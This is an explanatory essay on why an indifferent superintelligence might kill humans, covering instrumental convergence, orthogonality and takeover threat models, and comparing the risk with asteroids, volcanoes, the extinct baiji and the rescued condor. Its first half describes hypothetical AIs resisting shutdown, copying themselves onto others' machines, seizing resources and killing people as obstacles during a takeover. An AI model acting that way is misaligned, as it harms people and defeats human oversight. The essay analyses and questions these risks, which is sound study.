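# Why a superintelligence indifferent to humans could still kill them

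## The argument, and what indifference means

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task, including planning and engineering. Many of the researchers who take the danger from superintelligence seriously are worried about an AI that has no feelings about people either way and kills them in the course of doing something else. In fiction, by contrast, such machines usually turn on people out of hatred or fear.

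Many people find that picture odd because they expect an AI with no quarrel with humanity to get on with its own business. The physicist Frank Tipler has argued that resources are so plentiful that powerful machines will leave people alone, and *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) lists him among several writers with similar hopes. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber compared humans to ants, in remarks that a reader quoted in a 2016 comment on a blog post by the economist Bryan Caplan. He thought very smart AIs would mostly be interested in each other, as humans are, and said that humans have not wiped out the ants, "except for the few that invade our homes".

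The best-known reply comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. In his book chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), he wrote, "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you", and added that people are made of atoms the AI can use for something else. He was describing an AI with molecular nanotechnology (machinery that builds things atom by atom), which could rearrange the matter of the solar system with nobody able to stop it. Such an AI could kill people without singling them out, by choosing a new arrangement without regard to what happens to them.

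### Three meanings of "neutral"

Both sides of this exchange assume the AI is indifferent to humans, but some of their disagreement comes from using that word in different senses. It can mean that the AI has no preference between two futures that differ only in whether humans live, that the AI has no effect on humans, or that it has no goals at all, like the weather.

An agent is indifferent to something when it gives that thing no weight. This describes what the agent values but doesn't determine what it does. A logger who gives no weight to the beetles in a tree still cuts the tree down. He does so without malice, which would mean valuing the harm for its own sake. A process that wants nothing can also do harm. Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft of the same chapter, gives the example of natural selection, which is neither friendly nor hateful but doesn't leave organisms alone. Unlike the weather,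 an indifferent AI has goals and searches for ways to achieve them.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares turned the gap between weight and effect into a small piece of mathematics. They divide the universe into n regions. Region i is in some state sᵢ, and the agent's utility, a number for how good the whole arrangement is by its lights, is a sum over the regions:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent is indifferent to a region when that region's term in its utility function has the same value whatever state the region is in. This definition doesn't limit what the agent does to the region, even if humans live there. The region can still matter to the agent as a source of resources, because in the model, actions in one region can yield resources that the agent uses in another.

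Let u be the most the agent can achieve in the other regions without taking resources from the human one. Suppose that some course of action in the human region returns at least the resources it uses, as solar panels return the energy that went into making them, and that the resources gained would support a plan elsewhere worth more than u. Any strategy that takes nothing from the human region scores at most u + c. The strategy that uses those gains scores more than u + c, because c stays the same whatever happens to that region. So every optimal strategy takes resources from the human region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that their theorems are not difficult and will look trivial to anyone who already found the idea obvious.

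The theorem is also weaker than it may sound, because an agent could take resources from a region without killing anybody in it. A stronger result holds in a toy world from the same paper, where each region is a row of m bits. The agent can burn a bit, which ruins it for good and yields one unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1. Its utility is the number of 1s, weighted by region. If the human region has weight zero and the other regions start with at least m zeros in total, then every optimal strategy burns all the bits in the human region or all but one. The agent burns this many because the other regions have enough zeros to use the energy on. An AI whose goal is soon satisfied might stop earlier, and some safety proposals rest on that possibility.

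The model assumes an ideal maximiser that has no rivals and stands outside the world it acts on. It shows only that an agent can, logically, give humans no weight and still affect them. Whether a real AI would act this way depends on its goals and powers.

### Why a harmless-sounding goal is no safeguard

Two theses bear on the goals. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave them the names that have stuck.

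The orthogonality thesis is the claim that high intelligence can go together with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent values for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. If the thesis is right, a very intelligent agent would not necessarily see that killing people is wrong and refrain. That holds even if there are moral facts and anyone who fully grasps them will act on them, because an agent might plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp them. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. Such a man may be irrational, but he could still be very good at getting what he wants.

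Bostrom lists some limits to the thesis. A very simple mind may have no room for complicated goals, and a mind that badly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. More important here, the thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones people are likely to build. It therefore removes a reason to expect kindness without giving a reason to expect indifference.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different goals give reasons for the same intermediate steps. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the case for it in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He predicted that, without special precautions, a robot built to play chess would resist being switched off, copy itself onto other people's machines, and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety. Nobody has to program in these aims, because the robot can't play chess while switched off, and more computing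 power may improve its moves.

Bostrom's list of such steps covers staying in existence, keeping one's present final goals, becoming smarter, improving technology and acquiring resources. He dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People file tax returns without any drive to do so, because their other aims go better if they do. He also says the reasons for taking these steps don't always hold. An agent may not bother to gather resources if it lacks the technology to do so easily, or if competitors already hold them. He concedes that other superintelligences would complicate matters in ways nobody fully understands.

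Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post from a project at Utrecht University, raises a sharper objection to the chess example. It argues that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the possibilities its designers gave it to search. More computing power would never lead the program to look beyond them, because nothing there counts for or against its goal. This seems right about ordinary chess engines, which have no goals beyond the board and in that respect are more like the weather than an indifferent agent. But Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture on the paper, defines an intelligent system as one that takes actions in the world to accomplish its goal, and such a system can work out what would happen if someone switched it off. The objection limits the argument to AIs that plan about the real world, but leaves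 its implications for them unchanged.

### The argument in steps

With these pieces the argument can be set out in order:

1. The AI has great power: it can remake much of the Earth, and people cannot stop it.
2. More resources, or fewer obstacles, serve its goals.
3. Human survival has no weight in those goals.
4. Leaving people alive, with what they need to live, costs the AI something: materials forgone, time lost or a risk run.
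5. So people die, unless something protects them.

Steps 2 to 4 are meant to supply a motive. In his draft, Yudkowsky uses the term "Giant Cheesecake Fallacy" for assuming that a superintelligence would do something because it could. An example is concluding that the future will be full of enormous cheesecakes because a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities. Another of his examples is concluding, only from an AI's ability to wipe out humanity, that it would do so.

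Step 1 has many critics. In the 2016 exchange, Yudkowsky gave Caplan a four-part version of his case and asked which part he denied. Caplan replied "Agree" to the part on instrumental convergence, which included the claim that an AI would end up with fewer paperclips if it left people alive. He disagreed that AI was likely to gain ability very fast or to open up a very large lead, and he thought "not automatically nice" was a flimsy ground for worry. One can therefore accept the reasoning about motives and still doubt that any AI will be able to act on them. The word "superintelligence" already assumes most of step 1, so Caplan's doubt is really about whether, or how soon, one will exist.

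Most of the argument's force comes from the link between steps 3 and 4. If an agent gives human survival exactly zero weight, it gains nothing by sparing people, so it won't spare them if doing so sets back its goals even slightly. The abundance of resources elsewhere in the universe is therefore a poor objection. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) considers the suggestion that an AI would mine asteroids instead, since the Earth holds so little of the available energy. He replies that the AI can do both. It would still gain from using the living world if that world holds more energy than it takes to extract, however much is available elsewhere.

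The same comparison shows where the argument is fragile. If a tiny loss of resources could lead an agent with no concern for humans to kill them, a tiny amount of concern might lead it to spare them, and people have long disputed whether that would be enough. The comparison also assumes an agent that collects even small gains. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their results may not help much in predicting which strategies a limited algorithm would find, though they expect a sufficiently capable one to take such gains if it could work out how.

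### Four routes to the same end

"People die" in step 5 covers several different causes of death.

In Yudkowsky's sentence, the AI takes people's bodies, or the land and living things around them, to use as material for something else. Benson-Tilsen and Soares estimate that a square metre of land receives around 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and that the living matter on an average square metre holds around 10⁸ joules of chemical energy. Burning every living thing on a plot would thus yield, once, about as much energy as the Sun delivers to it in ten days. That gain is small, so as a motive it depends heavily on the AI giving human welfare exactly zero weight.

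People could also die from side effects of what the AI does. This possibility requires the fewest assumptions about the AI, because it does not have to want anything that people have, or think about them at all. In Soares's example, an AI encloses the Sun to capture its light, and the Earth freezes. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on Soares's post, thought it more important and more plausible that very fast industrial growth would wreck the climate first.

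An indifferent AI might also kill people because they are obstacles, like Schmidhuber's ants that invade homes. Bostrom remarks in a footnote that humans might be threats to a superintelligence and are certainly physical resources. People might try to switch the AI off. Soares adds that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which could be a serious rival even if they were not. He thinks killing people would be easier than monitoring all of them forever while some try to evade it. An AI that reasons this way still has no malice, since the deaths are only a means. This argument is in some tension with step 1, because the more completely the AI outmatches people, the less it has to fear from them. Christiano makes roughly this point. He considers the threat to a very powerful AI negligible, and finds killing more plausible from a weaker AI in the middle of a takeover,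 when it may have no other way to be sure of winning.

The AI can also withdraw support that people depend on. Suppose that AI systems run the farms and the power grid, and keep people supplied because human work is useful to them. Once machines do that work better, the AI systems no longer have that reason to supply people, and they use the land and electricity for other things. Soares compares this to how the number of horses fell after cars arrived.

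Soares calls the outcome overdetermined, meaning that any one of several causes would be enough. That is fair, but the causes are not independent. All four require a very powerful AI that gives people no weight, so an AI that cared enough about human survival would remove them all. A safeguard against only one cause, such as moving heavy industry off the planet, leaves the other three in place.

### Whether an AI would be indifferent

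According to the argument, a superintelligence will kill people if it gives human survival no weight and nothing protects them. The five steps do not establish that a superintelligence would give human survival no weight, because step 3 assumes it.

Soares presents his post as explaining why a "truly indifferent" AI would destroy life that originated on Earth. When commenters pressed him on whether an AI might care a little, he replied that the post did not argue for indifference, and that the case for expecting everyone to die needs it as a further step. One commenter complained that Yudkowsky had been telling podcast audiences that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. That warning requires both that a superintelligence would be indifferent and that an indifferent one would kill everyone. Someone who accepts the second claim but doubts the first has no reason to share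 Yudkowsky's near-certainty.

Soares also holds the second claim. He thinks that making an AI care about people even slightly, in a way that survives as it grows more capable and reflects on its values, is almost as hard as the whole problem of making AI do what people intend. *Resources for Chapter 5*, on the website for his and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also says that an AI is unlikely to care about people even a small amount. Christiano, who accepts much of the conditional, thinks an AI that doesn't care at all is possible, but that if AIs do kill humanity, a war between them or the struggle to take over is a more likely cause.

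## Asteroids and volcanoes: how people survive forces that do not care

People have survived for a very long time in a natural world that is indifferent to them. Fossils of early *Homo sapiens* from Morocco are about 315,000 years old. Eruptions and asteroid impacts can release far more energy than people can control, but they haven't killed everyone. If people can survive powerful, indifferent natural forces, perhaps they can survive a machine that is also powerful and indifferent. This is probably the strongest objection to the argument that an indifferent superintelligence could kill people, since it rests on a long record and doesn't assume the machine would be kind.

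### What the record of survival shows

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used that record to estimate how high the yearly risk from all natural causes together could have been, given that humans are still here. They couldn't measure the rate directly because humans have never gone extinct, and adding up the known hazards would leave out any that nobody has thought of.

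Suppose the risk stays the same every year, at a rate μ. The chance of surviving for t years is then e^(−μt). At a rate of about 1 in 14,000 a year, a species would have roughly a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years. Humans have lasted at least that long, so higher rates are almost certainly wrong. At 1 in 87,000 the chance of lasting would be one in ten, which makes higher rates unlikely but not absurd. The ceilings fall as the record gets longer:

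| Record used | Yearly risk almost certainly below | Yearly risk probably below |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (modern human fossils from Ethiopia) | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 87,000 |
| 315,000 years (the Moroccan fossils) | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 137,000 |
| 2 million years (the whole genus *Homo*) | 1 in 140,000 | 1 in 870,000 |

The true risk could be much lower than any of these figures.

A long record might just reflect luck, which is an obvious worry about the method, because only a species that has survived can look back at its own record. If a species needs a long time to develop the science for dating its own fossils, then every species that dates them will find a long history, however dangerous its world has been.

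Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this with four models of how long a species takes to develop science. In the simplest, science arrives by chance, with the same probability every year. Even when they made the expected wait longer than 20 billion years, the near-certain ceiling on the yearly risk of extinction rose only by a factor of 1.2, to about 1 in 12,000. It rose so little because, in a very dangerous world, the few species that develop science do so early, before something kills them. If extinction typically came after 1,000 years and science typically took a million, the survivors would look back on about 1,000 years of history, whereas humans look back on at least 200,000.

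Two other models, in which the chance grows with time or several steps have to happen in order, behave in much the same way unless their settings make early science next to impossible. The last model rules out early science by assuming that science always takes 200,000 years. Anyone able to ask the question would then find a record at least that long, and could learn nothing about the risk from it. The team finds such a rigid schedule implausible, because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. This evidence is suggestive, but making art early doesn't quite show that science could also have developed early.

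The ceilings also fit what researchers know about particular hazards. An asteroid at least 5 kilometres across hits the Earth about once in 6 million years. Huge volcanic eruptions are more frequent, and by one estimate those that throw out more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material happen about once in 17,000 years. If each had a good chance of killing everyone, humans would probably not be here. The most severe eruption of the past 2 million years was at Toba in Indonesia about 74,000 years ago, and communities in South Africa thrived before and after it. Some researchers argue that the human population shrank sharply at the time, but others dispute this.

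Extinction from natural causes is therefore rare on the timescale of a human life, or even of a civilisation. Nature is still not safe for species in general, since more than 99% of all the species that have ever existed are extinct.

### Why the record does not carry over to an AI

The ceilings apply only to risks that have stayed the same or fallen over human history. To show how far a new risk might exceed them, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite President Kennedy's estimate that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis were between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause human extinction, the risk of extinction that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the near-certain ceiling. They also list artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad abilities like a human's, among the technologies whose risks people should be slow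 to dismiss.

The main reason to expect more trouble from an indifferent AI than from indifferent weather is that natural forces don't search for anything. If people divert lava with a wall, it doesn't look for another way through, so a defence that works against it keeps working. If people fence off one source of metal, an AI that needs metal can look for other sources or for ways past the fence.

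This difference matters most for total extinction. According to the review *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, across all the environments people live in, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. Natural disasters rarely do this, because their effects are usually weaker in some places than others and nothing directs them towards the people they missed. An AI that had a use for the planet's whole surface, or that wanted nobody left who could switch it off, would have a reason to reach even remote islands.

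People can also breathe the Earth's air and live at its ordinary temperatures because their ancestors evolved here, not because indifferent forces are generally mild. Neither the Earth nor the Moon is trying to harm people, but someone without a spacesuit would die on the Moon within minutes. An AI that rearranged the Earth for its own purposes could choose from a very wide range of conditions, and people could survive in only a small part of that range.

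Conditions on Earth usually change slowly enough for many living things to move or adapt, but faster changes are more dangerous. The fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in the past 541 million years, about one every 30 million years, and some of them followed abrupt events such as asteroid impacts. A superintelligence able to build industry on a planetary scale might change the air or the temperature within years. People couldn't evolve that quickly, so they would have to protect themselves with technology, in competition with an AI that was better at it.

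Other human species are a closer precedent for living beside a more capable agent. They survived natural hazards for very long periods (*Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years), but Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that our own lineage probably drove some of them to extinction. Nobody could have predicted how those species would fare against *Homo sapiens* from the number of eruptions they had survived.

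The objection does show that great power and indifference are not enough, on their own, to kill everybody. Anyone who doubts that future AIs will pursue goals in the real world can still take some comfort from humanity's survival of asteroids and volcanoes.

### Defending the Earth against asteroids

Even against natural hazards, people haven't relied on luck alone. For most of human history, they protected themselves with things like fire, clothing, shelter and stored food, which let them live through winters that would otherwise have killed them. Planetary defence is too recent to explain how people survived the past 300,000 years, but it shows what protection from a natural hazard now requires.

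Defending the Earth against asteroids starts with finding them. Telescopes photograph the same patch of sky several times, and software picks out points of light that have moved against the stars. Astronomers calculate a rough orbit from a few of these positions, then refine it with further observations until they can predict close approaches years ahead. They know, for example, that the asteroid Apophis will pass about 32,000 kilometres above the Earth on 13 April 2029, as ETV Bharat's *Hera Probe Reveals Stadium-Sized Crater On Asteroid Hit By NASA Spacecraft* (2026) reports. *Planetary defense with the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) mission and prospects* (Rivkin and Cheng, 2023) reports that tens of thousands of asteroids and comets larger than 140 metres, big enough to devastate a region, orbit the Sun near the Earth. But astronomers have found fewer than half of them.

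NASA has tested one way to deflect a dangerous asteroid, which is to crash a spacecraft into it. On 26 September 2022, the DART spacecraft, which weighed about 500 kilograms, hit an asteroid called Dimorphos at about 6.1 kilometres a second. Dimorphos is about 150 metres wide and poses no threat to the Earth. It was a convenient target because it circles a larger asteroid, Didymos, and astronomers could time its orbit from the Earth before and after the impact. One orbit had taken about 11 hours and 55 minutes, and the collision shortened it by about 33 minutes, according to *Hera probe gets 1st good look at asteroid system* (2026). Researchers had mostly predicted a change of 8.8 to 17 minutes, according to *Light curves and colours of the ejecta from Dimorphos* (2023), so the actual change was roughly twice the top of that range.

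The lap got shorter because Dimorphos slowed by only about 2.7 millimetres a second and dropped into a slightly tighter orbit. Much of the push came from the asteroid's own rubble, which flew off the impact site and drove Dimorphos the other way, as exhaust drives a rocket. *Momentum transfer from the DART mission kinetic impact on asteroid Dimorphos* (2023) estimates that Dimorphos received about 3.6 times the spacecraft's momentum, if it is as dense as the asteroid it orbits.

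A change of 2.7 millimetres a second would shift an asteroid by about 85 kilometres in a year, ignoring the way an orbit can magnify the shift. The Earth's radius is about 6,400 kilometres, so people would have to deliver such a small nudge decades in advance to turn a direct hit into a miss. Finding asteroids early therefore matters as much as being able to push them. In a real emergency, people would need to change the asteroid's path around the Sun. Engadget's *NASA's DART mission left a stadium-sized crater in an asteroid* reports that NASA announced in March 2026 that DART had altered its target's path around the Sun too.

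In November 2026 the European Space Agency released close-up pictures, taken by its Hera probe, of the damage from a deliberate impact on the asteroid Dimorphos. IT-Online's *Hera reveals stadium-sized crater from controlled asteroid impact* (2026) describes a crater as wide as Dimorphos. The asteroid is now tumbling, and hundreds of previously unknown boulders are circling it and its companion asteroid. Scientists had disagreed about whether the impact would leave a crater. Deflecting an asteroid by hitting it has worked once, on a small asteroid, and the results surprised the people running the test.

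The deflection of Dimorphos worked because asteroids are predictable. Engineers could plan the collision knowing that the asteroid would not react. If it could have seen the spacecraft coming and moved aside, the problem would have been much harder, and more like dealing with an AI that has a goal to protect.

People have no equivalent of DART for the largest volcanic eruptions. In a flood basalt eruption, lava spreads over an enormous area, and geologists have linked several of these events to mass extinctions. Nobody knows how to prevent one or stop it once it has begun. People are safe from these eruptions mainly because they happen only about once every 20 to 30 million years, and that rarity comes from processes inside the Earth that have no bearing on what an AI would do.

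### A god who does not intervene

Some people's confidence that humanity will survive comes from a belief that extinction can't happen, rather than from the fossil record. In his essay *Beyond the Reach of God* (2008), Yudkowsky recalls once believing that human extinction was "not allowed". He thinks many atheists still believe something similar about the things they trust, such as technology or democracy, and assume that nothing really terrible can happen.

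Yudkowsky compares two universes to expose this assumption. In the one he believed in as a child, a loving God leaves people to fetch their own lemonade but steps in when things get bad enough, just as parents who want a self-reliant child still won't let a toddler be run over. The other universe runs like Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. Mathematicians have proved that such a grid can carry out any computation, so in principle it could contain thinking beings, some of whom might torture others. Whether anyone helped the victims would depend only on the starting pattern and the rules, and the rules contain nothing about suffering. Yudkowsky argues that people live in a universe of this kind.

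He also considers a God who never intervenes, and thinks this idea protects the belief from evidence. Such a God would leave people as exposed as they would be with no God at all. A superintelligence that kept out of human affairs would likewise leave people to deal with asteroids, diseases and one another. The AI in the argument would leave them even worse off, because it does interfere.

However, people can be unprotected without being in great danger. Nothing in physics forbids a fatal asteroid impact next year, but the risk that year from all natural causes together is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. Yudkowsky's thought experiment doesn't show that disaster is likely. He uses it to argue that survival isn't guaranteed, which he wants readers to accept before arguing about probabilities. He also thinks people can make the future fairer than physics does by building "guardrails", and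 planetary defence is a modest example.

The fear of a power with no built-in goodness is much older than computers. In *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, the historian Thomas Moynihan traces it to late medieval theologians such as William of Ockham, who wanted to put no limits on God's freedom. They distinguished what God has chosen to do from the far wider range of things God could do, which frightened people. Moynihan compares this distinction to the modern one between AIs that share human aims and AIs that don't. He thinks AI could pose an extreme risk despite the worry's religious ancestry, but he advises people to watch for places where old religious expectations distort their thinking about it.

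### Deep atheism and the temptation to take control

In *Deep atheism and AI risk* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls Yudkowsky's outlook "deep atheism." A "shallow" atheist has stopped believing in God, while a "deep" atheist has also stopped trusting other things, including nature and intelligence, to do God's job. Carlsmith illustrates misplaced trust with Timothy Treadwell, the subject of Werner Herzog's film *Grizzly Man*, who tried to treat wild bears gently until one ate him.

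The mistrust rests on an argument about what to expect before looking at the evidence. If a perfectly good God had made everything, then whatever exists would be good in some way, even if people couldn't see how. Without God, nothing connects what exists to what is good. Carlsmith imagines shaking a box of sand. The sand could fall into the shape of a castle, but it almost certainly won't. If good futures are similarly rare among possible futures, one that nobody steers will probably not be good. It needn't be actively bad either, and Carlsmith calls it "blank". Yudkowsky thinks nothing connects intelligence to what is good either, which is another way to arrive at the orthogonality thesis.

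Carlsmith questions how much this establishes. The comparison depends on what one counts as good. If someone wants only that nobody suffers, nearly every arrangement of sand is fine. Evidence also quickly overrides expectations formed in advance. Most arrangements of atoms aren't cars, for example, yet there are plenty of cars. So whether to trust nature, a parent or a government depends mainly on how each has behaved, and some may deserve a lot of trust. Michael Nielsen's *Notes on deep atheism* (2025) goes further and explores a more hopeful attitude that he calls "optimistic cosmism".

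Carlsmith also discusses the writer Kaj Sotala's point that vigilance uses resources, and that the mere possibility of danger doesn't justify using them. This seems right about asteroids. The fossil record suggests that natural risks are low, so it is sensible to pay for telescopes and a few test missions and do little more. The risk from a superintelligence is harder to judge this way because none has existed, so there is no record to consult.

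Carlsmith's larger worry is where the mistrust leads. He borrows two terms from Chinese thought, yang for acting and controlling, and yin for receiving and letting go. Deep atheism is a call to yang, because if nobody is looking after the world, people must do it themselves. Yudkowsky has written, "Let go of the steering wheel, and the Future crashes." The economist Robin Hanson has accused people who worry about AI of wanting too much control over the values that steer the future. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith finds parts of this charge implausible but thinks Hanson is pointing at a real discomfort. In the final essay, he says that much of the series has been about problems with yang.

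The idea that people can't safely leave power with any agent whose values differ from their own is dangerous because it applies to other people as well as to AIs. A company or government that reasoned this way might conclude that it had to seize control of the most powerful AI before its rivals did. An AI could apply the same reasoning to humans. Carlsmith mentions a more personal version of the mistake, in which someone decides that everyone else is a child and ends up with nobody to look up to.

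Deep atheists don't have to go that far. Yudkowsky counts himself on the side of humanity as a whole, and Carlsmith names other people's hearts as a possible source of trust. The argument about indifference concerns an agent too powerful to stop, so it is a reason to be wary of anyone who would hold that much power, including people sure of their own good intentions. It supports dividing power at least as well as it supports being the first to gain it.

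## The Yangtze river dolphin and the California condor: extinction as a by-product and survival by protection

The way people treat the wild animals living alongside them is a closer comparison than an asteroid, because people have goals and look for ways past obstacles. People are close to indifferent towards most of these animals. A shipping company, for example, doesn't want to hurt the animals under its boats but doesn't plan its routes to avoid them.

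The baiji, a dolphin from the Yangtze river in China, and the California condor, a North American vulture, both came close to extinction in the late twentieth century. Surveys in the late 1990s found only 13 baiji, and in 1987 the only condors left were 27 birds in captivity. The baiji has almost certainly died out since then, but there are now about 600 condors because people captured all the remaining wild birds, bred them, and have looked after their descendants ever since.

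### How the baiji disappeared

The baiji lived only in the middle and lower Yangtze, two large lakes connected to it, and one neighbouring river. Thousands may have lived there in the 1950s, according to Osterloff's *The baiji*, an article for the Natural History Museum in London. The IUCN Cetacean Specialist Group's *Yangtze River Dolphin (Baiji)* gives figures of about 400 for 1980 and 13 for the surveys of 1997 to 1999.

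Fishing was probably the main cause of the baiji's decline. Dolphins that became tangled in fishing nets or long lines of hooks couldn't surface to breathe, and fishermen also caught the fish that baiji ate. Ships also killed baiji, which had poor eyesight and relied on sound, so engine noise made it harder for them to avoid propellers. Dams closed off many of the Yangtze's tributaries, and from 1981 the Gezhouba Dam blocked the upper end of the baiji's range. The current carried pollution farther downstream.

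No one had to want the baiji dead for it to die out. Barbara Taylor, one of the scientists who later searched for the species, told Live Science, in *Dolphin Species Goes Extinct Due to Humans*, that even out-of-control whaling had not wiped out any species, and that accidental deaths were more insidious. One likely reason is that whalers earn less as whales become scarce, so they have some incentive to stop before the last one is dead. This incentive can fail, as it did with Steller's sea cow, a giant relative of the manatee that people had exterminated by 1768. But a fisherman whose nets drown dolphins doesn't have it at all, because he earns his living from fish and his income doesn't fall as the dolphins run out. An AI that harmed people as a by-product of pursuing something else would lack this incentive for the same reason.

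In 2006 a team spent six weeks looking and listening for baiji from several boats, covering the species' whole historical range in the main river. The survey found none, as Turvey, Pitman and colleagues reported in *First human-caused extinction of a cetacean species?* (2007). (Cetaceans are whales, dolphins and porpoises.) The last verified records are a pregnant female that stranded in November 2001 and an animal photographed in May 2002. People have claimed sightings since, but nobody has confirmed one.

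*Spatial and temporal extinction dynamics in a freshwater cetacean* (Turvey, Barrett and colleagues, 2010) found that the baiji became rarer nearly everywhere at once, with no major shrinkage of its range in the main river, even in the last decade before it vanished. The study used 406 records of last sightings, mostly from interviews with 599 people in fishing communities along the river. Researchers had believed that the baiji retreated to a few stretches of river, but these were probably just the places where monitors had been looking.

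### Protection that came too late

People were not wholly indifferent to the baiji. From the late 1970s China passed laws against harmful fishing methods and set up reserves along the Yangtze. But officials found the rules difficult or impossible to enforce. Ships still had to pass through the reserves to reach inland ports, and polluted water flowed in from upstream. Baiji also seem to have left the reserves to follow migrating fish up and down the river.

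A better plan was to breed baiji in an oxbow lake, a former bend of the river with no ship traffic and less fishing. Conservationists moved one dolphin there in the 1990s, but it died after getting caught in fishing gear that nobody had removed. Experts disagreed for years about whether to concentrate on the lake or the river, and neither got much money. An international effort with a budget and a detailed plan began only in 2004, probably too late to find any animals to breed.

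The baiji therefore died out even though humans gave its survival some weight. They cared too little, or organised their efforts too badly, to stop fishing and shipping on one of the busiest rivers in the world. A superintelligence that cared equally little about humans might still protect them better, because it might not have to persuade thousands of fishermen to obey it. One that gave human survival no weight would not plan to protect them at all.

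The Yangtze finless porpoise lives in the same river and faces the same threats. According to *Genome Sequence of the Freshwater Yangtze Finless Porpoise*, its numbers in the main river fell from more than 2,500 in 1991 to 505 in 2012. This time people have acted sooner, establishing protected populations outside the river, and China has imposed a ten-year fishing ban on the Yangtze. *Rebuilding the critically endangered Yangtze finless porpoise population* describes how two porpoises from a protected population went back into the river in 2023 and soon met a wild one. The species is still critically endangered, so it's too early to call this a success.

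### How people saved the condor

By 1982 only 23 California condors remained in the wild, according to *Reducing Lead on the Landscape*. Lead poisoning was one cause of their decline. Condors eat dead animals, including those that hunters have shot, and swallow fragments of lead bullets with the meat. The hunters were after other animals and poisoned the condors unintentionally, just as people killed the dolphins in nets set for something else.

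The rescuers captured all the remaining wild condors. When they caught the last one in 1987, the species was extinct in the wild and only 27 birds were left, all in captivity, as *Effectiveness of Action to Reduce Exposure of Free-Ranging California Condors* recounts. Captive breeding worked well enough for releases to begin in 1992. In December 2025 there were 607 birds, 392 of them flying free, according to Human Progress' *California Condors Likely Tending First Northern Wild Egg in Century*. The local news site BenitoLink published a slightly lower 2026 count of 596 birds, 381 of them wild.

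The wild population is less secure than these totals suggest. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *2025 California Condor Population Status* (2026) records that in 2025, 16 wild chicks survived long enough to leave the nest and keepers released 46 captive birds. Even with those 62 additions, the wild population grew by only about 20, so roughly 40 birds must have died or gone back into captivity, and the population would have shrunk without the releases.

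Bakker, Doak and colleagues measured this more carefully in *Behavioral shifts mask the success of legislation and outreach for endangered species* (2026), using data on two flocks in California from 1996 to 2023. They found that without releases, the California population would shrink by 2.9% a year, halving in about 24 years. Lead caused 62% of the deaths with a known cause in one flock and 44% in the other. A third flock, in the Mexican state of Baja California, hardly encounters lead and would grow by 1.7% a year without releases.

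California banned lead ammunition for most hunting in condor country in 2008 and for all hunting in the state in 2019, yet condors there now have more lead in their blood than before. Bakker and colleagues traced the rise to two changes. Condors had become wilder and ate less often at the feeding stations where staff put out clean carcasses, and people had begun shooting more wild pigs, apparently often with illegal lead bullets. After allowing for these changes, the team found that the bans and outreach to hunters had reduced poisoning. Even so, the condors' protectors have to keep adjusting as the birds and the hunters change what they do.

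Staff tag wild condors and check on them almost daily. In the Grand Canyon area they also regularly trap condors to test their blood for lead, and treat those with dangerous levels before releasing them. The Peregrine Fund (2026), a non-profit that manages the flock in Arizona and Utah and runs the largest captive-breeding programme, has a condor budget of $3.27 million for the 2026 financial year but expects to raise only $1.825 million of that. It has spent $30 million on condors over 30 years and thinks recovery will cost another $100 million over the next 30.

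The whole condor programme costs more than the Fund's budget, because other organisations look after other flocks. But even ten times that budget would be about a millionth of what the American economy produces in a year. Keeping condors alive is cheap relative to what humans could spend, yet the money still runs short because almost everyone who could pay has other uses for it.

The rescue also meant keeping the condors in captivity for several years. A stronger party that wanted to preserve humanity using as few resources as possible might likewise keep only a small captive population, which is not what most people mean by survival.

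### Counting the extinctions that didn't happen

Two species can't show how often protection prevents extinction. Bolam, Mair and colleagues (2021), in *How many bird and mammal extinctions has recent conservation action prevented?*, tried to estimate this for 1993 to 2020. Such estimates are difficult because nobody can observe what would have happened to a species without protection.

The researchers began with birds and mammals that had been endangered or worse at some time since 1993. They kept species that had fewer than 250 adults at some point, faced continuing threats, and had people working to save them. After other specialists checked the list, 39 birds and 21 mammals remained. Then 28 people assessed the birds and 26 assessed the mammals. Working separately and anonymously, they estimated the probability that each species would have died out in the wild by 2020 if all conservation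 work had stopped in 1993, giving a lowest plausible figure, a highest and a best guess. They then saw one another's answers, discussed every species by phone, and privately revised their figures.

Bolam and colleagues counted a species as saved if the median best guess was at least 90% under the strict standard, or above 50% under the looser one. They also counted nine species that were extinct in the wild at some point in the period, since those had survived only in captivity.

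| | Extinctions prevented, 1993–2020 | Known or strongly suspected extinctions since 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 21 to 32 | 10 |
| Mammals | 7 to 16 | 5 |
| Total | 28 to 48 | 15 |

Without conservation, around three to four times as many of these animals would have died out. The condor is one of the birds that met the strict standard.

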